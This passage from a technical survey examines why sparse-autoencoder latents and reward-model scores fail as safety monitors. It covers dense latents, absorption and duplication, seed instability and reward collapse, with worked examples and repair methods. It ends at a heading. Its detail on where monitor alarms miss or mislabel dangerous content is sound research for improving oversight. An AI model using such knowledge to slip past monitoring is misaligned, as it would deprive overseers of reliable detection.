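The evidence for the two views conflicts less than it seems. Sun and colleagues make a good case that the dense subspace comes from the language model and not from SAE training. Smith and colleagues show that individual dense latents are usually hard to interpret. Both would be true if SAEs found the right subspace but learned arbitrary axes within it, and the differences between seeds suggest that this often happens.

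The retraining test covers only the last layer, where dense latents are unusually common, and it would give the same result if the model made no use of the subspace. Sun and colleagues think it likely that some dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features, but they cannot yet tell these apart from truly dense signals. They explain less than half of the dense latents they found. Developers therefore have little reason to trust the label of any one latent in the dense subspace, although they have good reason to keep the subspace itself.

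### A latent that flags 200,000 tokens per million

Suppose a latent on a watchlist fires on 20% of tokens, so it flags 200,000 of every million. If 100 of those million tokens are dangerous and the latent fires on all 100, its recall is perfect, but only one flag in 2,000 is correct. If it fired independently on each token, a harmless 20-token message would have a 99% chance of triggering at least one flag.

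Better labels can't solve this. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{fires}) = \frac{P(\text{fires} \mid \text{danger})\,P(\text{danger})}{P(\text{fires})} \le \frac{P(\text{danger})}{0.2}.$$

Seeing a latent fire can make danger at most five times as likely as before if the latent fires on one token in five, and at most 10,000 times as likely if it fires on one token in 10,000.

The size of the activation may still be useful. If a higher threshold left only 400 flagged tokens, 80 of them dangerous, recall would drop to 80% but one flag in five would be correct. Such a threshold can exist only if the latent tends to activate more strongly on dangerous text than on other text.

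Subtracting one latent's value from the other's in an antipodal pair gives a signed number, which can also carry information that neither latent has alone. For the entropy pair, this number indicates how uncertain the model is, which might help a reviewer even though each latent is useless as an on/off alarm. Context-binding pairs are much less suitable for a watchlist because a label that fits one text can be wrong for the next.

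### What filtering removes

Leaving dense latents off a watchlist does little harm, because they make poor alarms. But the filter that removes them should use firing rates measured on ordinary traffic. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists latents that fire on over 90% of tokens, and one of them is labeled "symbols and formatting elements commonly used in programming or markup languages". A latent for code could be rare in general text but dense in a coding assistant's traffic. Likewise, a latent for malware could look dense if the developer measured its firing rate mostly on attacks.

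Deleting dense latents from a trained SAE is harmful because it removes their part of the reconstruction, which can include the direction of greatest variance and signals for position and uncertainty. If someone then used the SAE to trace how the model reached an answer, these influences would be part of the unexplained error.

If a penalty prevents dense latents from forming, the reconstruction can stay nearly as good, but the same signals may be spread over many narrower latents. This affects users of Gemma Scope 2, who can't inspect dense latents that its SAEs never learned. Smith and colleagues had not tested whether their penalty helps or harms practical tasks such as probing. A developer who needs one of these signals can train a probe on the original activations, which still contain it.

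## Latents that copy, split or absorb one another

A latent can fire at a sensible rate, on text that fits its label, and still be misleading because of the other latents in the dictionary. For example, a latent for words that start with S might fire on seven of ten such words but not on "short", "small" and "sound", which other latents cover.

This is absorption, and it is easy to confuse with duplication and splitting:

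| Fault | What the dictionary holds for the ten S-words | What someone reading the labels finds |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Two latents with nearly the same direction, both firing on all ten | "Starts with S", twice |
| Splitting | Narrower latents only, such as one for S-nouns and one for S-verbs | No general label |
| Absorption | A general latent that fires on seven, plus one latent each for "short", "small" and "sound" | "Starts with S", with no sign of the exceptions |

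Splitting usually shows up when researchers train a wider SAE on the same model. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Researchers can see this from the labels. Absorption is harder to notice because people write labels from the texts on which a latent fires, and those texts all fit the label. The texts it misses also follow no rule that a person would guess. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a latent for words starting with S that misses an arbitrary 5% of them.

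### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Suppose the activations for the ten words have four coordinates. The first is 1 for every S-word, and the other three are 1 only for "short", "small" and "sound" respectively. The activation for "short" is then $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and the seven remaining words all have $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Two dictionaries of four latents, each with directions of length one, reconstruct all ten words perfectly:

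| Dictionary | Direction for S | Direction for "short" | Active latents, all ten words | L1 sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $(1,0,0,0)$ | $(0,1,0,0)$ | 13 | 13 |
| Absorbed | $(1,0,0,0)$ | $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | 10 | 11.24 |

In the separate dictionary, "short" activates the S-latent and its own latent, each at 1. In the absorbed dictionary, a single latent with the value $\sqrt{2}$ replaces both. The L1 sum is therefore $7 + 3\sqrt{2} = 11.24$, and the loss is $1.76\lambda$ lower. The absorbed dictionary also does better under TopK with $k = 1$, where it leaves no squared error on the three words, while the separate dictionary leaves an error of 1 on each.

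The saving doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the general feature has strength $a$ and the specific one has strength $b$, two perpendicular latents cost $a + b$ and one diagonal latent costs $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$, which is always less. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, extend this to partial absorption. If the specific latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general feature, the L1 cost is

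$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \sqrt{\alpha^2 a^2 + b^2},$$

which falls all the way from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. With $a = b = 1$ it goes from 2 to 1.62 at the halfway point and 1.41 at the end. So the L1 penalty keeps pushing until the general latent is completely silent.

An ordinary encoder can easily produce the gap. With weights $(1, -1, -1, -1)$, the S-latent has a pre-activation of 1 on the seven plain words and 0 on the other three. Its decoder direction is still exactly right, so inspecting that direction does not reveal the gap. *A is for Absorption* (2024), the first account of the fault, reports this pattern in an SAE trained on four artificial features, one of which could occur only together with another. The general latent had a perfect decoder direction, but its encoder kept it from firing on the specific cases. The specific latent's decoder direction was the sum of the two features.

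### Measuring it with first letters

The usual test for absorption relies on spelling, since a word's first letter is a label that costs nothing. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the procedure, which for the letter S goes roughly as follows:

1. Train a probe on the language model's activations to detect words that start with S.
2. Find the main SAE latent or latents for the same task.
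3. Collect the test words that the probe gets right but on which the main latents are silent.
4. Check whether some other latent fires on each of these words, points in a similar direction to the probe, and supplies much of the activation along that direction.

In the worked example, the probe's direction would be $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The latent for "short" has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with this direction and supplies the entire S-component of the word. The same is true of the latents for "small" and "sound", so the absorption rate is 30%.

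The original test found absorbing latents by ablation (removing a latent and measuring the effect on the model). *SAEBench* instead measures each latent's contribution to the probe, which works more consistently across layers. It also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents share the missing part.

The test is of limited use for safety work because its first step is to train a probe on labelled examples. A developer who has no labelled examples of a dangerous concept can't train the probe, and so can't use it to find the gaps in that concept's latent. If the developer has enough examples, the probe itself could serve as the monitor.

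### Counting duplicates

To count duplicates, researchers compute the cosine similarity of each pair of decoder directions and count the pairs above a cutoff. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, use 0.7 and check their results at cutoffs from 0.6 to 0.9. They compare decoders because those directions determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction. They also argue that sparsity already discourages similar encoders, since two latents that always fire together could be merged to reduce the number of active latents. This argument doesn't cover exact copies like latents A and D under a pure L1 penalty, because merging them leaves the penalty unchanged. No term in the standard loss discourages two latents from adding the same thing on different tokens.

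The absorbed S-dictionary has no true copies, but it can appear to have them if the similarity cutoff is too low. The S-latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the three word latents, which have a similarity of 0.5 with one another. There are therefore three apparent duplicate pairs at a cutoff of 0.7 and none at 0.8.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, use a stricter and less arbitrary count. They group latents so that every pair within a group exceeds the cutoff, call every latent in a group of two or more a duplicate, and average the result over cutoffs of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They then report the share of latents that are neither dead nor duplicated,

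$$\text{usable fraction} = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{dead}} + \bar{N}_{\text{dup}}}{m},$$

where $m$ is the size of the dictionary and a latent is dead if it fires on fewer than one token in a million. In the S-dictionary, the S-latent can form a group with only one word latent, because the word latents are too unlike each other. The count is 2 at the two lower cutoffs and 0 at the two higher ones. The average is 1, and the usable fraction is 75%. No single cutoff gives that figure, and it treats a near-perfect copy and a latent that merely overlaps with another as faults of the same kind.

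Decoder directions also don't show when latents fire. In one SAE with about 65,000 latents on the small language model Pythia-160M, Zhang and Wang found a latent for "the" and another for possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but in a sample where one fired 316 times and the other 57, they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Across the SAEs they checked, an average of 21.5% of pairs with similar decoders fired in largely separate places. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly within the places where the other did.

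They suggest that this kind of containment fits absorption, while separate firing fits sharding. This test can't be reliable, because a fully absorbed latent never fires alongside the latent that absorbed it. The S-latent and the "short" latent, for example, would look like shards.

Latents with similar decoders are most common among the latents that account for the largest share of activation, where they do the most harm. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by their average share of the total activation on each input. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

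### Another seed, another dictionary

SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features depending on the seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed of an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, and just 30% of the features were shared between runs. They saw the same problem across three language models, two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at equal sparsity. The seed would hardly matter if an SAE simply uncovered the features that a language model uses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break down activations, and not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

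Retraining the SAE therefore invalidates many of the monitor's labels, and a concept with a clean latent in one run may have none in the next.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes the result look less alarming. The latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the language model's predictions. The others have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial triggers. They also tend to lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces in every run, so training with different seeds seems to produce different axes for the same subspace, much as it does for dense latents. In an artificial version of the problem, SAEs recovered the subspace spanned by a group of true features but not the features themselves.

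This is only partly reassuring for safety, because a latent for a rare kind of dangerous request would have little effect on average reconstruction even if losing it were harmful.

### Solving for each input separately

Choi and colleagues blame part of the seed problem on the encoder. Because it applies the same weights to every input in a single step, its values are often not the best ones for the current dictionary, and the dictionary then learns from them. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. At each training step it does the following:

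1. For every activation vector, run 30 iterations of a standard solver to find the non-negative latent values $\mathbf{a}$ that minimize $\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf{x} - W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert_1$.
2. Keep the latents with nonzero values and refit those values without the penalty, which undoes the shrinkage that L1 causes.
3. Hold the values fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error plus a penalty on similar latents.

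The penalty applies only to latents that are active on the same input. For each active latent, $s$ is its highest cosine similarity with any other active latent. If $s$ exceeds a margin $\mu$, the penalty adds a term that grows with $(s-\mu)^2$.

Choi and colleagues tested their explanation on artificial data by freezing a trained dictionary and replacing the encoder's values with individually optimized ones. For a ReLU SAE on 3,072 true features, the correlation with the true values rose from 0.83 to 0.98. With 12,288 true features, where the SAE had learned a poor dictionary, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17. Better values can't fix a poor dictionary after training, so they have to be available during training.

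On real activations, the researchers compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on two small language models and two image models. They matched latents one to one between seeds, then measured how similar the matched directions were and how well the matched latents' values correlated:

| Design | Similarity of directions | Correlation of values | Usable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
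| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| MP-SAE (picks latents one at a time) | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| iSAE (discourages ambiguous combinations) | 0.77 | 0.43 | 98% |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

ConSDL improved the two consistency measures by 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of the six, which includes some weak competitors. Against the best design on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia-160M they were −0.8% and 1.1%, so most of the advantage comes from the image models and GPT-2.

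A high usable fraction is also weak evidence of reproducibility. In the table, Matryoshka SAEs had almost no dead or duplicate latents, but their directions agreed less between seeds than those of any other design.

### Copies that raise the score

Duplicates can make a dictionary look more reproducible than it is. Suppose two runs have one direction that matches perfectly and four that match poorly, with similarities of 0.2, for an average of 0.36. If both runs replaced three of the poorly matched latents with copies of the good one, the average would rise to 0.84, even though no new directions would match and each dictionary would have three fewer distinct directions.

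Choi and colleagues found a milder version of this in their own method. On the image model CLIP, the similarity between runs was 0.85 without the similarity penalty, compared with 0.78 for the full method. But without the penalty, 5,564 of the 12,288 latents were duplicates, compared with 1 in the full method. Removing duplicates at a cutoff of 0.6 discarded 41% of the latents and lowered the score to 0.78. On Pythia-160M, the same step lowered it from 0.84 to 0.79, slightly below the full method's 0.81. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret when a paper does not also report duplicates.

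Without the refitting step, ConSDL failed outright on Pythia-160M. Even with the similarity penalty, 8,652 latents were dead.

With 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M, the method took about 10 times as long per token to train as a TopK SAE and about 22 times as long to run. The running time matters more for a monitor, which has to process every token of live traffic. Choi and colleagues have not shown that the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

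There is also little reason to expect ConSDL to prevent absorption. In the S-dictionary, the S-latent and the "short" latent are never active on the same word, so a penalty on similar co-active latents is zero. The artificial data can't test whether ConSDL prevents absorption, because Choi and colleagues drew the true features independently, and none was a more specific case of another. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out absorption either, because the loss favors it and every run could reach the same absorbed solution.

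### Penalties and nested dictionaries

Other repairs target absorption more directly. An orthogonality penalty, used in a design called OrtSAE, pushes similar decoder directions apart whether or not the latents fire together. It would penalize the absorbed S-dictionary for its similarities of 0.71 but would not penalize the separate one.

The consistency penalty of Jin and colleagues also takes activity into account. For each latent $i$, it finds the latent $j$ with the most similar decoder direction and adds

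$$\rho_{ij}^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert + \lVert Z_j\rVert\big),$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is their cosine similarity (or zero if it is negative) and $\lVert Z_i\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of latent $i$'s squared values over a batch of inputs. If the ten S-words are the batch, every similarity in the separate dictionary is zero and so is the penalty. In the absorbed one, each latent contributes $0.5 \times (\sqrt{7} + \sqrt{2}) = 2.03$. Weighting by activity puts the strongest pressure on strong, frequent latents and leaves new or rare ones freer to develop.

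Jin and colleagues describe this as a theoretical guarantee against absorption, subject to a condition that held for 88% of the absorption pairs they checked. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Leaving the weight $\rho^2$ aside, the penalty on a pair is lowest at

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{A/B}},$$

where $A$ is the total squared strength of the general feature on inputs where it occurs alone, and $B$ is that of the specific feature. The median ratio $A/B$ in their data was about 82, which puts the minimum at about 10% absorption instead of zero.

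Matryoshka SAEs change the reconstruction task instead. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) explain in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, training adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, the smallest of which contains only the first few latents. If the S-latent is in the smallest dictionary and the word latents are not, that dictionary's squared error rises from 1 to 2 when the S-latent does not fire on "short". Over the three words, absorption now adds 3 to the reconstruction error and lowers the sparsity penalty by only $1.76\lambda$.

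Jin and colleagues compared these methods on one layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active at a time, and five seeds each:

| Design | Absorption | Average similarity to nearest latent | Preservation of model outputs (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 19.1% | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 8.2% | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| Consistency penalty | 6.6% | 0.10 | 0.963 |
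| Matryoshka | 3.6% | 0.19 | 0.960 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption by a clear margin. Jin and colleagues set them aside because they hurt reconstruction, but the loss here is only 0.002, which is probably worth accepting for someone who needs general latents without gaps. The difference between the two penalties is within the variation across seeds. The designs barely differed in splitting, with each needing an average of between 1.04 and 1.10 latents to detect a first letter.

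None of these repairs increases the compute needed to run the SAE. The orthogonality penalty makes training less than 10% slower if developers compute it only every fifth step and within random blocks of the dictionary, and the consistency penalty slows training slightly more. In Choi and colleagues' timings, Matryoshka training took about 44% longer per token than BatchTopK on Pythia-160M.

Matryoshka SAEs have low absorption, but Choi and colleagues found that they agree poorly between seeds. Martin-Linares and Ling tried to fix this by repeatedly retraining a Matryoshka SAE, each time carrying over the encoder directions that contributed most to the language model's predictions. After seven rounds, a core of 197 latents remained out of about 65,000. When they started a new SAE with this core, its latents stayed in use, whereas those in a random core of the same size almost stopped activating.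 The seven rounds are not independent evidence for the core, because each one copied and froze the directions that the previous round had selected. Each new SAE also learns its own thresholds and decoder directions, so even a core latent can behave differently in a new SAE.

### Whether a right set of units exists

All these repairs treat splitting and absorption as errors. But splitting may instead reflect a real hierarchy in what the language model has learned. Mathematics includes algebra and geometry, for example, and a dictionary with room for both may just be more detailed.

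Dorrell shows that splitting is not evidence about how a language model represents concepts. Suppose one latent stands for "dog" and another for "labrador", so the "labrador" latent is always off when the "dog" latent is off. Dorrell proves that no optimal dictionary under the L1 loss contains two such latents unless their directions are identical. The loss is lower if the categories exclude each other, either because the general latent disappears (splitting) or because it comes to mean "any dog that has no latent of its own" (absorption). This would happen however the language model represented dogs. Because the proof assumes that every latent value is optimal, a better encoder would not remove the problem.

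Splitting also has no natural stopping point. An input that activates two latents would always incur a smaller sparsity penalty with a single latent pointing in its direction, for the same reason that $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ is less than $a+b$. With enough latents, the optimal dictionary can give every input its own latent.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) tests whether real SAEs approach a canonical set of units, meaning a complete and unique list of features that can't be divided further. Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a large SAE into a smaller one. Some could replace a similar latent in the smaller SAE, but others improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many latents from large SAEs were combinations of simpler ones.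 The absorbed latent for "short" would similarly split into "starts with S" and "short". Leask and colleagues therefore advise choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, unless someone finds a better way to identify the units.

This is strong evidence that current SAEs don't find canonical units, but weaker evidence that no such units exist. Known biases in the loss would produce the same compounds even if the language model did have a canonical set of features. Ordinary SAEs also often missed the true set of features in Choi and colleagues' artificial data, though a better method found it almost perfectly. On real activations, even that method falls well short of full agreement between seeds. Real features may be harder to find, or they may not be sparse sums of fixed directions.

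### When merging loses information

Splitting can be seen as a fault or as an achievement. Choi and colleagues found one latent for golden retrievers in a small ConSDL dictionary and six related ones, for features such as fur, tails and puppies, in a dictionary four times as large. They present this as finer detail. About half of the consistent latents in their small dictionaries had at least two counterparts in the large ones, compared with 12–37% for ReLU SAEs. By the usual definition, ConSDL therefore showed more splitting than ReLU SAEs.

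The six latents had similarities of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original and about 0.5 with each other. The latents for "short", "small" and "sound" have nearly the same similarities, 0.71 and 0.5. So each retriever latent may combine a shared "retriever" component with a detail of its own. If the large dictionary has no latent for retrievers in general, these more specific latents have replaced the general one.

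Merging is the wrong remedy for the S-words because, although it would restore a latent that fires on all ten, the dictionary would no longer represent "short" and "small" differently. The separate dictionary keeps both kinds of information but needs three more active latents. An absorption score doesn't show which of these outcomes has occurred. When Jin and colleagues removed the restrictions limiting their penalty to similar latents, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction got much worse and the remaining latents overlapped more. They acknowledge that even the restricted penalty may suppress a real distinction between features whose directions are moderately similar.

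How much useful information is lost by merging latents also depends on what they are used for. Zhang and Wang added the directions of their "the" and "whose" latents to the language model's activations and found nearly the same effect on its output, with a similarity of 0.94. Someone tracing how the model computes its answers could treat the two as one. But a monitor uses the firing pattern as well as the direction. Suppose one latent for exploit code fires on security advisories and another, with nearly the same direction, fires on requests to attack a system. A merged latent would flag both, so the alarm could no longer distinguish advisories from attack requests.

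A developer can check this before merging by running both latents on labelled examples of each context. The examples should come from the traffic the monitor will run on, because relations between latents change with the data. Dorrell tested about 3,700 latents of an SAE on GPT-2 small and found no forbidden general-and-specific pairs on the kind of web text used for training. Such pairs did appear on French and German Wikipedia and on code. A latent for French loan words, rare in English text, fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

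## Reward models whose scores stop discriminating

Unlike an SAE, a reward model is trained on comparisons, so its loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. It can therefore rank responses well even when its scores are almost useless for triggering an alarm.

### A loss with no zero point

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives a response with score $r$ a strength of $e^{r}$ and sets its chance of winning a comparison to its share of the pair's total strength. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, this chance equals $\sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}})$, where $\sigma$ is now the logistic function. The loss for the pair is

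$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{win}} - r_{\text{lose}}).$$

A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

The loss stays the same if each prompt's scores shift by a different constant, as *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) points out. Suppose the two responses to one prompt score 3 and 1, and those to another score −4 and −6. The loss is the same for both prompts, but an alarm that flags scores below 0 would flag both responses to the second prompt and neither response to the first. In practice the offsets aren't completely arbitrary, because the model scores every prompt with the same weights, but the loss doesn't guarantee that a score means the same thing from one prompt to the next.

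A related failure can occur in a language model that learns directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *ECHO* (2026) traces collapsed text generation to an offset in the model's last hidden state that the preferred and rejected responses share. The ranking loss barely penalizes this offset, so ranking accuracy on new pairs stayed high while the generated text collapsed. Across runs, that accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an outside judge's verdict.

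Several methods give the scores a meaningful zero point. The simplest is to subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which cancels any constant shared by that prompt's scores. A monitor could use a standard refusal as the reference, but this would require scoring one more response per prompt. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) instead lets judges choose an "outside option" if they would accept none of the responses. A positive score then means that a response is more likely than not to be preferred to this option.

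*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) treats the quality of each response as a bell curve. Comparisons alone cannot determine the curve's mean or standard deviation, so the paper adds labels for whether the response's quality exceeds two fixed levels. For example, if the quality exceeds 0 with probability 84% and 1 with probability 50%, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

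### Scalar scores in 2026

Reward models that output a single number are still common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry the most common objective, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. But developers now have other sources of reward. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program, such as a unit test. A third option is a language model that grades responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

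Scalar models compare well with judges that write out their reasoning. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on responses that differ in style, with prompts that call for different styles. Scalar models best balanced accuracy with consistency when prompts were reworded. Even the best scores, though, were only 70% for ranking pairs and 49% for picking the right response from a set, where guessing among four would give 25%.

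### What a loss of 0.693 means

If a reward model gives every response the same score, the score gap in each pair is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, per pair. A loss that stays near this value is a first sign of collapse that is easy to check.

Comparing a reward model's loss with a constant model's loss of 0.693 can give a false alarm. A model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, with a score gap of about 3.3 on every pair, has the same loss as a constant model because the loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The comparison can also miss scores that have nearly collapsed. A model that ranks every pair correctly, but with a gap of only 0.01, has a loss of 0.688. It helps to look at the accuracy and the typical gap as well as the loss.

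Sometimes equal scores are the best a scalar model can do. Suppose three equal groups of judges rank three responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because the score differences A−B, B−C and C−A must sum to zero and so can't all be positive. The best scalar model scores all three responses equally and has a loss of 0.693, while a model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.637. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) separates the loss caused by such disagreement from the loss caused by a poor internal representation of the responses.

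### The same set of scores for every prompt

In 2023, Ziang Song and colleagues reported that late in training, reward models gave the responses to very different prompts the same distribution of scores. This failure, which they called reward collapse, leaves the ranking of responses intact.

Their explanation starts from training on full rankings. Suppose that $n$ responses to a prompt have scores between 0 and 1, with $r_1$ for the best and $r_n$ for the worst. Training maximizes

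$$\sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j),$$

where the utility $U$ rewards larger gaps. The standard loss corresponds to $U(x) = \log\sigma(x)$. The prompt does not appear in this sum. If a large network trains until it reaches the best possible value for each prompt separately, every prompt with $n$ ranked responses therefore ends up with the same $n$ scores.

For four responses and the linear utility $U(x) = x$, the sum is $3r_1 + r_2 - r_3 - 3r_4$. It is largest when the first two scores are 1 and the last two are 0. For $U(x) = \log x$, maximizing the sum means maximizing the product of the six gaps. The outer scores are again 1 and 0, and by symmetry the middle two are $\tfrac12 + a$ and $\tfrac12 - a$. The product is $2a(\tfrac14 - a^2)^2$, which peaks at $a = 1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$.

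| Utility | Range of scores | Best scores for four ranked responses |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| $\log x$ | 0 to 1 | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| $\log\sigma(x)$ | 0 to 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| $\log\sigma(x)$ | 0 to 10 | 10, 6.7, 3.3, 0 |

The standard utility appears twice because its result depends on the range. It is nearly a straight line over a short range, so it splits the responses into two groups, but over a longer range its curvature spreads them almost evenly.

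The right spread of scores depends on the prompt. A question about the capital of New Zealand has right and wrong answers, so scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 for four responses may be appropriate. Short stories about a best friend vary by degrees, so their scores should be spread more evenly. Giving every prompt 1, 1, 0, 0 would have worse consequences in an alarm, because a threshold of 0.5 would always flag the lower two responses, whether all four were harmless or all four dangerous.

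Song and colleagues proposed choosing the utility function according to the prompt, for instance a nearly linear one for closed questions and a more curved one for open-ended tasks. In their experiments, this significantly reduced reward collapse and made the spacing of the scores more meaningful. But someone first has to sort the prompts, the scores still have no zero point, and the best response still gets the highest possible score even if all the responses are bad.

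The derivation also assumes consistent rankings and training to the limit. If judges compare the same pair repeatedly and disagree, the best gap between the two scores is finite and depends on the strength of the preference. It is 2.2 when 90% favour one response and 0.4 when 60% do. Stopping training early also helps, because the scores have not yet settled into the common pattern. Reward collapse is therefore a greater danger when each ranking appears only once and is treated as certain, and the network is large enough to memorize it.

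### Correct rankings with tiny gaps

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the scores are nearly equal, training changes the language model very little, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with the variance of the scores for responses $y$ and $y'$ that the language model might write to the same prompt:

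$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount provably grows at least in proportion to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the reward. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this lower bound tenfold.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as the ground truth in place of human judgment. Five of the reward models differed in how much of their training data consisted of the language model's own responses. The researchers made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth scores without changing their order. They put all scores on a common scale.

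| Source of the scores | Variance | Accuracy on the language model's own responses | Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on its own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on none of its own responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth with smaller gaps | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with small gaps between its scores improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of epochs, one imperfect reward model even worked better than the ground truth. After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on the language model's own responses had a correlation of −0.28. Variance and accuracy combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The negative correlation is weak evidence about accuracy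 in general, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the language model.

Small gaps between scores do no harm when the task is to pick the best of several responses to one prompt. Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task. Small gaps can be a problem for a threshold alarm, which compares scores across prompts. Suppose each prompt shifts its scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and good responses always score 0.1 above bad ones to the same prompt. Accuracy within each prompt is 100%, but the AUROC for good and bad responses to different prompts is only 0.53. With a gap of 3, it would be 0.98.

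The variance also depends on which language model wrote the responses. When Razin and colleagues paired four public reward models with several language models, the best reward model differed between language models. A reward model that separates the outputs of one language model may barely separate those of its successor, so a developer would have to check the score gaps again after each upgrade.

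### Scores that pile up at the maximum

Graders with a fixed top score can also fail to distinguish between outputs because they give many of them that score. *GRRM* (2026) reports that judges are often too generous in this way when they score translations one at a time, and that judging the candidates as a group reduced the problem.

Ties can also become more common as the language model improves. *ConRub-Med* (2026) reports that during training on open-ended medical questions, exact ties rose from 2.8% in the first epoch to 7.7% in the third, and the share of ties at the maximum score rose from 65% to 85%. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), about 24.5% of groups of responses got identical scores, again mostly high ones. A common training method, GRPO, compares each score with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group with identical scores.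 The paper's method retrains the rubric when the scores stop being informative, and the share of tied groups did not keep rising, whereas it reached 44% under an earlier method with a fixed schedule.

Other measures of training health may not reveal the problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks such as the puzzle game Sokoban and found that reward variance fell toward zero on more and more prompts. This variance was largely unrelated to response length or to response entropy, a metric developers often track.

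Scores can cluster near the maximum without any fault in the reward model, because the responses may really have become equally good. A developer can check whether the model is at fault by scoring a fixed set of older responses whose quality is known to differ. This check requires the raw scores, because the gaps between scores are not enough to detect saturation. *Focal Reward* (2026) shows that adding a constant to a criterion's scores changes the measured saturation but leaves every gap the same.

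The opposite error is to give different scores to responses that deserve a tie. The "Ties" part of the benchmark RewardBench 2 covers prompts that can have several correct answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) explains that this part checks whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. If two correct answers score 5 and 4 and the best wrong one scores 3.5, the model passes the first test and fails the second. The paper proposes grouping similar scores and treating them as equal. On the paper's own measures, this improved the balance between ignoring trivial differences and detecting real ones for every reward model tested.

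### Length and style

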